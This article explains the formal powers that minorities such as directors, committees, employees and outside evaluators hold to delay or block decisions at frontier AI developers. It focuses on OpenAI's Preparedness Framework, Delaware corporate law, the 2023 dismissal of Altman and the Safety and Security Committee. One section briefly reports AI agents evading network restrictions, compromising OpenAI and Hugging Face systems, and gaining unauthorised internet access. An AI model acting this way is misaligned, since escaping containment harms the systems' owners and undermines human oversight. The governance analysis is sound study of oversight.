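# Minority powers to delay, question or block decisions at frontier AI developers

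## What a minority can do inside an AI company

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Managers at these companies decide which models to train, use internally and release. A minority power is a formal right over those decisions held by people who cannot make them, such as a single director, a board committee, trustees, employees or outside evaluators. Some minority powers only oblige managers to answer questions, while others can delay a release for weeks or stop it. The argument for these powers is that people under pressure to ship may discount a danger, though objections take time and may be mistaken.

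In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced security concerns (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The company itself announced the delay. A formal minority power is useful in the opposite case, when researchers object but management wants to go ahead.

### How a release decision is made

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure for handling risks of "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Before a release, staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group judges whether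 the model has crossed a threshold. "High" means that the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it opens an unprecedented new one. If the model is over a threshold, the group also reads a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions.

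An objection by OpenAI's advisory group stops a release only if the chief executive or the board acts on it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the release decision. Managers appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. They can also decide without the group, which OpenAI states has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

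In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the text, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, under the 2025 framework management decides what resources the safety work gets and judges its results.

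### What a check at release misses

A veto over public release does not cover how a company uses a model internally, whether before release or instead of it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define "internal deployment" as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. They expected companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because a system that automates AI research gives its owner a growing lead, and selling access would share that lead with others. In April 2025, they found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, and they proposed a dedicated oversight board for it.

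*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents in internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave the incident and early evidence of the Astra model's cyber capabilities as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. On 20 September, another model in training exploited a configuration flaw and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI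 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Parts of the 2025 framework apply before release. It covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance the capability frontier, and it requires safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Later rules apply to particular stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Guidelines that OpenAI proposed in September apply to reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, but not to internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted.

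Anyone with a right to object needs to know which decisions the right covers. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. These earlier decisions also determine much of the evidence an objector will have when the release comes up for approval.

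### The powers in rising order

Recording an objection is the weakest power. Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern about a suspected breach of the framework, and the company promises to track and investigate it, but the decision can go ahead in the meantime. A written warning still makes it harder for a manager to claim afterwards that nobody knew about the concern.

A right to scrutiny is a power to obtain information, force a review or require written reasons. At OpenAI, employees may request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive material.

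A delay right lets its holder hold up a decision for a time or until someone meets stated conditions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a very short one that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident. When the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule applies to training runs, tests and other uses of the models with tools. Because the rule comes from management, it lets staff pause a running experiment but gives them no power to stop a chief executive who is determined to change it.

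A veto blocks a decision for as long as its holder objects. Among the safety bodies, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to having one, since it can require the company to halt a release. Investors' vetoes are more familiar. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that venture capital firms commonly take board seats and preferred shares when they fund a startup, and that these shares often let them veto certain major corporate actions. Those vetoes protect the investors' money, but they also show that a company can raise capital and grow while someone outside management can block some of its decisions.

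The strongest power is to remove the executives. OpenAI's board used it on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fan and Nguyen recount that employees and investors pressed for his return, and that within five days he was back under a reconstituted board. Dismissal changes who makes every later decision, but it is a clumsy way to settle a dispute over one model, and directors may hesitate to use it for that.

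So the order reflects the legal force of these powers, and their influence may rank differently. Rosenbacke and colleagues count only the power to actually stop a decision as the ability to say no, which excludes recommendations, requests for delay and published concerns. But they also write that the most informative number about control is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop them. By that measure, a modest right to demand reasons could achieve more than a veto its holder is afraid to use.

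### Who holds them

Directors and trustees have the most authority but usually the least direct knowledge, since they learn about a model mainly from reports that managers prepare. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who own no equity in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors, are even further removed. A director or trustee who objects risks losing the seat and some standing among peers, but seldom a livelihood.

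Employees are closest to the evidence because they run the tests and read the logs. But each sees only a part, and an isolated observation may reveal little, as with the traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May. Employees can also lose a job, a promotion or shares in the company if they challenge a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through, and they would keep challengers' names out of the public record. They compare this with Toyota, where any worker on the line can pull a cord that stops the factory and nobody may punish them for it.

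Outside reviewers bring expertise and some distance from the developer, but they depend on what it lets them see. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI decides whether a release warrants third-party testing. A reviewer who presses too hard risks losing future access and, if the developer pays, future income. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to permanent, employee-level access for outside evaluators, and Altman followed. Assessors with continuing access to a company's systems, documents or staff, known as embedded evaluators, should know far more than earlier reviewers did, but access alone does not let them stop anything.

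A director with a vote may need a test result that only an employee has, and such information usually reaches directors through the managers whose decision is in dispute.

### What one director can do under Delaware law

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their boards start from Delaware's default rules. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs its management. A majority of the total number of directors makes a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors make a quorum and three of those five can carry a motion. A single dissenter can argue, vote no and ask for the minutes to record the dissent, but cannot block a release or dismiss the chief executive.

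Staying away rarely helps either. If all nine seats are full, four absent directors still leave five, which is enough for a quorum. Absences matter more when seats are vacant. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, held that the sole remaining director of Applied Energetics could not validly act for a board with three seats. By the same reasoning, a nine-seat board with only six directors in office still needs five to meet, so two absentees could prevent a meeting. But by default a majority of the directors in office may fill vacancies even without a quorum, so the other four could appoint new directors and proceed.

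A board may act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing or electronically, so a single director can veto this procedure and force the others to meet. The majority can still approve the same proposal at the meeting, so refusing to sign gains the director only a short delay and a chance to ask questions in front of colleagues. Section 141 sets no notice period for board meetings, so the length of the delay will depend mostly on the company's bylaws.

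Each director also has two individual rights. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, a director can ask the Court of Chancery to order an overdue annual stockholders' meeting, for instance when 13 months have passed since the last one and the company has set no date. Section 220, which is more useful in a dispute about safety, lets any director examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can go to court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. A stockholder, by contrast, has to state a proper purpose in detail and in most cases gets only a defined list of documents, such as board minutes. As worded, the director's right could extend to test results and incident logs, although a judge may attach conditions.

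A lone director who suspects that management has played down a danger can find out a good deal, put it before the board and slow an attempt to decide by email, but needs other directors' votes to do more.

Companies can write stronger rights into their own documents. The charter (the certificate of incorporation) or the bylaws may require more than a simple majority of directors. If approval takes seven votes out of nine, three directors can block it. The charter may also give some directors more votes than others, and a board may delegate much of its authority to a committee of as few as one director. A right is usually harder to remove from the charter than from a board resolution, because a board majority can ordinarily undo its own resolution, while a change to the charter generally needs the stockholders as well.

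A dissenting director's job security depends on who elected them. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. But if the charter lets a particular class of shares elect a director, only that class can vote to remove the director without cause. A company can use this rule to protect a safety-minded director who casts an unpopular vote.

### What public benefit status adds

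OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. This gives a director legal ground to favour a slower release that costs stockholders money, though the other directors don't have to agree.

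The law protects directors on both sides of such an argument. A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The public, though the intended beneficiary, has no claim against a director based on the company's stated purpose. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a private company they need at least 2 percent of the shares, which would be worth $10 billion in a company valued at $500 billion. In a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a listing would let far more investors sue.

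A ruling of 29 July 2026 shows how wide the protection is. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), stockholders of MPower Financing, a student lender and public benefit corporation, challenged a rescue deal that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25 percent to about 85 percent. The court dismissed the claim. The stockholders had criticized the search for a better price but had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the other interests they had to weigh. The dispute concerned a change of control, and no court has applied the ruling to the release of an AI model. But the same statutory protection covers any decision that involves the balancing duty, so a board that documents its reasoning before releasing a risky model could probably rely on it.

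### Which developers have a body that can hold a release

| Developer | Body able to delay a release against management's wish | Where control rests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes: the Safety and Security Committee; the board can also reverse management's decision | The OpenAI nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Indirect: the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some directors, and a board majority could hold a release | Stockholders and the trust, through the directors each elects |
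| Google DeepMind | Not established | Alphabet, its parent company |
| Meta | Not established | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, through shares with extra votes |
| xAI | Not established | Elon Musk, its founder |
| Microsoft | Not established | A board elected by dispersed shareholders |

"Not established" means the company may or may not have such a body. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to say publicly whether it has one. The last column matters as much as the middle one. An independent committee at a founder-controlled company may have a formal right to delay decisions, but a founder with most of the votes can usually replace the directors who use it. A parent company can likewise overrule its subsidiary.

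### False alarms, missed hazards and the cost of delay

Power to stop decisions will sometimes be used to stop a safe one, which is a false alarm. When people lack that power or are too cautious to use it, a dangerous decision will sometimes go through, which is a missed hazard. Making objections easier tends to reduce missed hazards but produce more false alarms. Better information can reduce both, which is the main argument for rights to scrutiny. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a team that cannot tell whether an alert is real must treat it as real, an explicit choice to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed hazards.

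The two errors are not equally visible. The attack on Hugging Face left a victim and an investigation, but withholding a model leaves neither. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Nobody can observe what would have happened after a public release, or show conclusively whether the delay was necessary.

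Delay has drawbacks even when the objection is right. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security reported significant costs and delays to research, and an estimated 20 percent increase in the computing needed to run the monitored models. A pause can also hold up safety research that uses the same systems, which may be why OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved projects to more secure environments.

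If a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. A rival's decision could therefore shorten a delay that depends on those requirements.

These pauses give some idea of what is lost through delay. But because OpenAI's management ordered all of them, they cannot show whether a minority with its own power to call a stop would have prevented more harm for the same loss.

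### Questions for comparing the powers

We can compare the powers of a board committee, an engineer and an outside evaluator by asking six questions. Who holds the power? What triggers it? What does it do to the decision? Who can override it, and how? What protects the holder from retaliation? How often has anyone used it, and what happened afterward?

Management appoints the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, who are company leaders. A report on a model's capabilities triggers the group's review, which ends in a recommendation. The chief executive can override that recommendation or decide without waiting for it. Members serve one-year terms that management may decline to renew, and the framework gives them no special protection against non-renewal. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but its list of disclosures does not include how often management has rejected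 the group's advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept "we have not yet stopped anything" as an honest answer about whether a power to stop has been used, but they regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as a claim rather than a fact.

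## OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. As a majority of the board, they needed no other votes. But they were a minority against OpenAI's staff, its investors and Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power. When Altman returned five days later, three of the four gave up their seats. The case is a test of whether a formal power is effective when the people who must carry out a decision refuse to do so.

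### The board and its legal powers

Three of the directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre. When it announced Altman's removal, OpenAI (2023) stressed that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

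Formally, nobody could overrule OpenAI's board. Fan and Nguyen explain that the board governed a nonprofit, which controlled OpenAI's for-profit business through a wholly owned company. The directors had to put the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AI ahead of investors' profits. Microsoft owned a minority share of the business and had no vote.

Altman's critics on the board needed a majority to use its powers. Sutskever testified about the timing of Altman's removal on 1 October 2025, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against Altman and the company. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that he had considered proposing the removal for at least a year. He waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several members left the board in quick succession.

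### How the directors built their case

Toner said in her deposition that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). After further discussions, the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

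Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired.

In their public statement, the directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work. They gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though they wanted him to stay as president. He resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the public did, and it first responded by saying that it remained committed to "Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

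### Why Altman came back

By the next day, the press reported that the directors, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. On 19 November they instead replaced Murati, who had been pushing for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

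According to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter on 20 November threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and resigned. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts the number of signatories above 750, probably because people kept signing after the first count, in which case the company must have had more than 700 employees. The signatories wrote that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and they rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast for safety. They asked for two new lead independent directors and named Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd.

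Some employees signed the letter without much enthusiasm for Altman. Murati signed three days after the board acted on material she had supplied. Sutskever also signed, although he had written the case for dismissal. He said at the 2026 trial that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. The letter showed that the staff would not work under this board, but it was a poor measure of how many trusted Altman.

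Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy staff shares at a valuation that press reports put at about $86 billion, and the dismissal threw the sale into doubt. Nobody has established how much this influenced the signatories. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own equity, but his lawyer told him not to say what it was worth.

Microsoft made the threat to resign credible. On 20 November it announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab at the company, and according to the letter it had assured OpenAI's employees of jobs for all of them. Employees who resigned could therefore expect to keep working with most of the same colleagues. Microsoft also supplied the computing power OpenAI needed and had licences to much of OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the time that his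 company was "below them, above them, around them", as the former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis recalled at the trial.

Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had obtained a veto over some mergers. OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely, and to help it instead. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, had pressed for this clause. According to his notes, which Tech Brew describes, he discovered as Microsoft's 2019 investment closed that the deal let Microsoft veto any merger under the clause.

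During the crisis, the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the proposal would have had Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership. He testified that he opposed it but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner has publicly disputed this, saying that she did not arrange the call with Anthropic and that the other directors did not support a merger. Sutskever said the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

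Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors could outvote him and keep Altman out, because the board had only four members once Altman and Brockman were gone. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Sutskever recalled, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. A board prepared to accept that outcome could have kept Altman out, but it could not make anyone work for it and would have governed a company with few staff.

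The directors gave way, but they still had some bargaining power. OpenAI announced an agreement late on 21 November. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their seats on the board. Taylor became chairman of a new board, whose other members were Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, says that the departing directors also made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the inquiry ended.

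### What the directors say they had not been told

Toner learned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT when she saw screenshots on Twitter. She said so publicly in May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*) and later repeated it under oath. She said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but that it convinced her Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him. Zilis, a director at the time whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice.

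Other complaints involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body through which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed systems before release. Futurism reports that Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip this review. TokenFeed adds that she checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and made sure the model went through the review anyway.

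In his memo, Sutskever had cited what appears to be the same episode as an example of Altman lying. Under questioning, he conceded that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. The directors thus received a serious allegation that Sutskever knew only second-hand, along with screenshots from the person who knew most about it.

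Two further allegations concern the earlier GPT-4 model. According to the summary of the New Yorker investigation, directors discovered that safety panels had not approved certain GPT-4 features, although Altman had assured them otherwise. The summary says they also learned that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and that Altman had not told them. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also lists a deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. The claim about the approvals rests on magazine reporting and is weaker than Murati's sworn account. If the reports are right, the India release is the clearest case of a system reaching users without the required review.

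The review itself may not have caught much in those years. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test them for safety, and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Even a director who knew that a model had passed the review would have had little idea how safe it was.

McCauley testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. According to the same report on the lawsuit, Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board, after Toner published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety record. If so, the directors had reason to doubt what Altman told them about each other as well as about the company's products.

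### The WilmerHale review and Altman's account

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly and had not warned the main people affected, investigated fully or let Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval.

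WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. That fits most of what the directors have said since. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. However, some of the alleged dishonesty was about whether systems had passed a safety review. A board that cannot trust what it is told about safety reviews has a safety problem even if it knows of no dangerous product, so the breakdown of trust is hard to separate from safety.

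Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions, because it produced no written report, as Tech Brew notes. Zilis testified that she was most troubled that the firm, in her view, had not told the public what really happened. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he had been too far removed from the inquiry to judge it.

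Altman has said that he was "super confused" by his dismissal. He also said he meant to accept it until others fought back, but thezvi writes in *OpenAI #16* that the New Yorker's reporting suggests otherwise. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman at the trial whether he was an honest person, he first answered "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes. When the lawyer asked him about statements by former colleagues, including Murati, he repeatedly said he had not seen their testimony, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

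### What the trial changed and what it left open

Early press reports described the dismissal as a clash between Altman and Brockman, who favoured commercial growth, and Sutskever and his allies, who favoured the nonprofit's mission. The sworn evidence is much more about candour and management. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes Murati's complaint in testimony that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever has since named Murati as the source of most of his screenshots, which changes the picture of her own role. He also corrected a 2025 Wall Street Journal article which said he had expected employees to cheer, saying he had expected them not to "feel strongly either way".

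The witnesses had their own interests. Musk runs a competing AI company. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of the old board's process helps OpenAI, so it deserves some caution. But his admission that he had not checked his claims damages his reputation, which makes it easier to believe.

Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. On 18 May 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late, according to WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach of OpenAI's nonprofit mission. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer was preparing an appeal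 and that an antitrust question remained unresolved. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the court did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they were right to dismiss him.

### Would a right to delay have helped?

There is good evidence that the directors lacked information. Toner, McCauley and Zilis all testified that they did, and WilmerHale confirmed that the board had lost trust in Altman, though OpenAI's summary of the firm's review does not state whether he had misled the board. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) found a similar weakness in the arrangements that followed, because the board still got its information from safety groups appointed by management. It proposed that the board ratify these appointments and that the groups' members be protected from removal.

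A right to delay releases would not have solved this problem by itself, since directors cannot delay a launch they have not heard about. The directors would also have needed a rule barring any release until they had received the safety board's written approval. Under that rule, management could not have launched ChatGPT, as it did, without telling the directors. The India release would have been harder to cover because Microsoft carried it out, so the rule would have had to bind Microsoft too.

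The four directors who voted to remove Altman could also have ordered an outside investigation, required notice of every launch or forbidden any release without the safety board's approval. A lack of smaller powers is therefore a less convincing explanation for the dismissal. Fan and Nguyen argue that the board lacked strong means of enforcement against a dominant chief executive. They are partly right, because most lesser orders would have depended on Altman to carry them out and report back honestly, which the directors doubted he would do. But an outside investigation would not have relied on him in the same way, and the directors did not try one first.

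The lack of a power short of removal mattered more in the year before, when Sutskever thought removing Altman was not feasible. Critics in the minority on the board could ask questions but could not order anything. If two or three directors had been able to delay a release until they received answers, they might have tested Altman's candour over a single product, long before they had to decide whether to dismiss him. The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in 2024, can now require a delay. Still, much of Sutskever's memo was about how Altman treated his executives, and delaying a model would not have resolved that.

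Misjudgment best explains why the dismissal failed. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. His memo suggested people the directors might question, but he did not know whether anyone had done so, and he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. When the lawyer examining him asked why not, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." The directors misread the staff and announced their decision without examples to persuade employees or an agreement with Microsoft. Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and she wanted Altman back despite her own complaints about him.

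The dismissal itself needed delaying. The directors could have put Altman on leave while outside lawyers interviewed the people named in the memo. They would then have had either firmer evidence to show Shear, Microsoft and the staff, or a reason to choose a milder measure. WilmerHale's review took about three months, a long time for a company to have a temporary chief executive, but a shorter inquiry could at least have established whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

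The four directors who voted to remove Altman had some reason to fear waiting. If they had opened an inquiry first, Altman would have had weeks to win over one of them, and losing one would have left the board tied at three against three with all six members voting. Sutskever, one of the four, changed sides within three days of the announcement, under pressure from colleagues who thought the company was collapsing.

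## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to delay releases

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, has the power to hold back a model. OpenAI gave it that power after directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 without first trying to hold back a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice. There is no public case of the committee stopping a release that management insisted on.

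### From advisory group to oversight committee

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, soon after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. The two had helped lead its research on long-term AI risks, and OpenAI reportedly disbanded their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024), four directors led the new committee: Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee had 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) reported that the other members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of several safety and security teams. Many of the committee's members were therefore assessing their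 own work.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Altman left the committee. Company leaders would brief the members on safety tests for major releases, and safety staff would meet them regularly. The members would also approve the framework that set the criteria for a launch.

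The committee gained authority to delay a release until OpenAI dealt with safety concerns, but it would oversee launches "along with the full board". That wording left it unclear whether the committee's four members could delay a launch that the other directors wanted. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in more detail in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

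### What the 2025 agreements allow

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, which would make it easier to raise money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had powers over the nonprofit, each set conditions for not objecting. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the Safety and Security Committee remained a committee of the nonprofit.

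The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, states that the committee has, and will keep, the authority to make the company reduce a model's risks. The committee can go as far as stopping a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds that OpenAI applies. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes nearly identical conditions, under which the committee has "the power and authority to require mitigation measures", including a halt. The committee can therefore stop a model that has passed every test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Neither set of conditions includes a time limit, so on paper the power amounts to a veto.

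California's agreement also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. This could matter more than the power to halt a release, which the committee can use only if it learns of a problem. A right of approval would require managers to come to the committee first. The details are in a contract between the nonprofit and the company, which OpenAI had to send to California's attorney general but has not made public.

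On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A director who votes for a costly delay on safety grounds therefore has firmer legal support than a director of a typical public benefit corporation, who must balance the two.

Nothing in California's agreement lets management overrule the committee. The nonprofit's full board is more likely to interfere with it, because the board created the committee's authority by resolution and the agreement does not protect the members from removal. After a dispute, a majority of the board could probably replace them. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before changing the committee's authority. If the board took away the power to halt releases, the attorney general could argue in the San Francisco Superior Court that OpenAI had broken its promise that the committee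 would keep that power.

### What counts as safety and security

The California agreement does not define "safety and security". Kolter reads the phrase broadly to include cyberattacks, biological weapons, the security of a model's numerical weights, and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health, as O'Brien reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). His reading does not bind the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and campaigners who follow OpenAI's restructuring, has asked whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. A military contract raises obvious safety questions, but managers could treat it as an ordinary commercial decision.

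It is also unclear how early in a model's development the committee can intervene. Its general oversight extends to "model development and deployment", which should include training and internal tests, but the agreement explicitly lets it stop only releases. The unpublished contract determines whether managers need the committee's approval before they run a dangerous internal test.

### Two formal requests for delay

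In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered on 12 May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes a passage from the transcript in which he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

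The delays caused by requests for data suggest that a right to scrutinize a release can slow it even if no one orders a halt. If managers wait for the committee's final review, and the committee won't finish until it has seen another test, the release is delayed. A member who would hesitate to accuse colleagues of recklessness can ask for a missing result with little personal risk.

The public does not know which models the committee delayed, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. A two-day wait for paperwork and a two-month redesign would both fit Kolter's description. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee caught real hazards or raised false alarms, or whether managers had already planned to wait.

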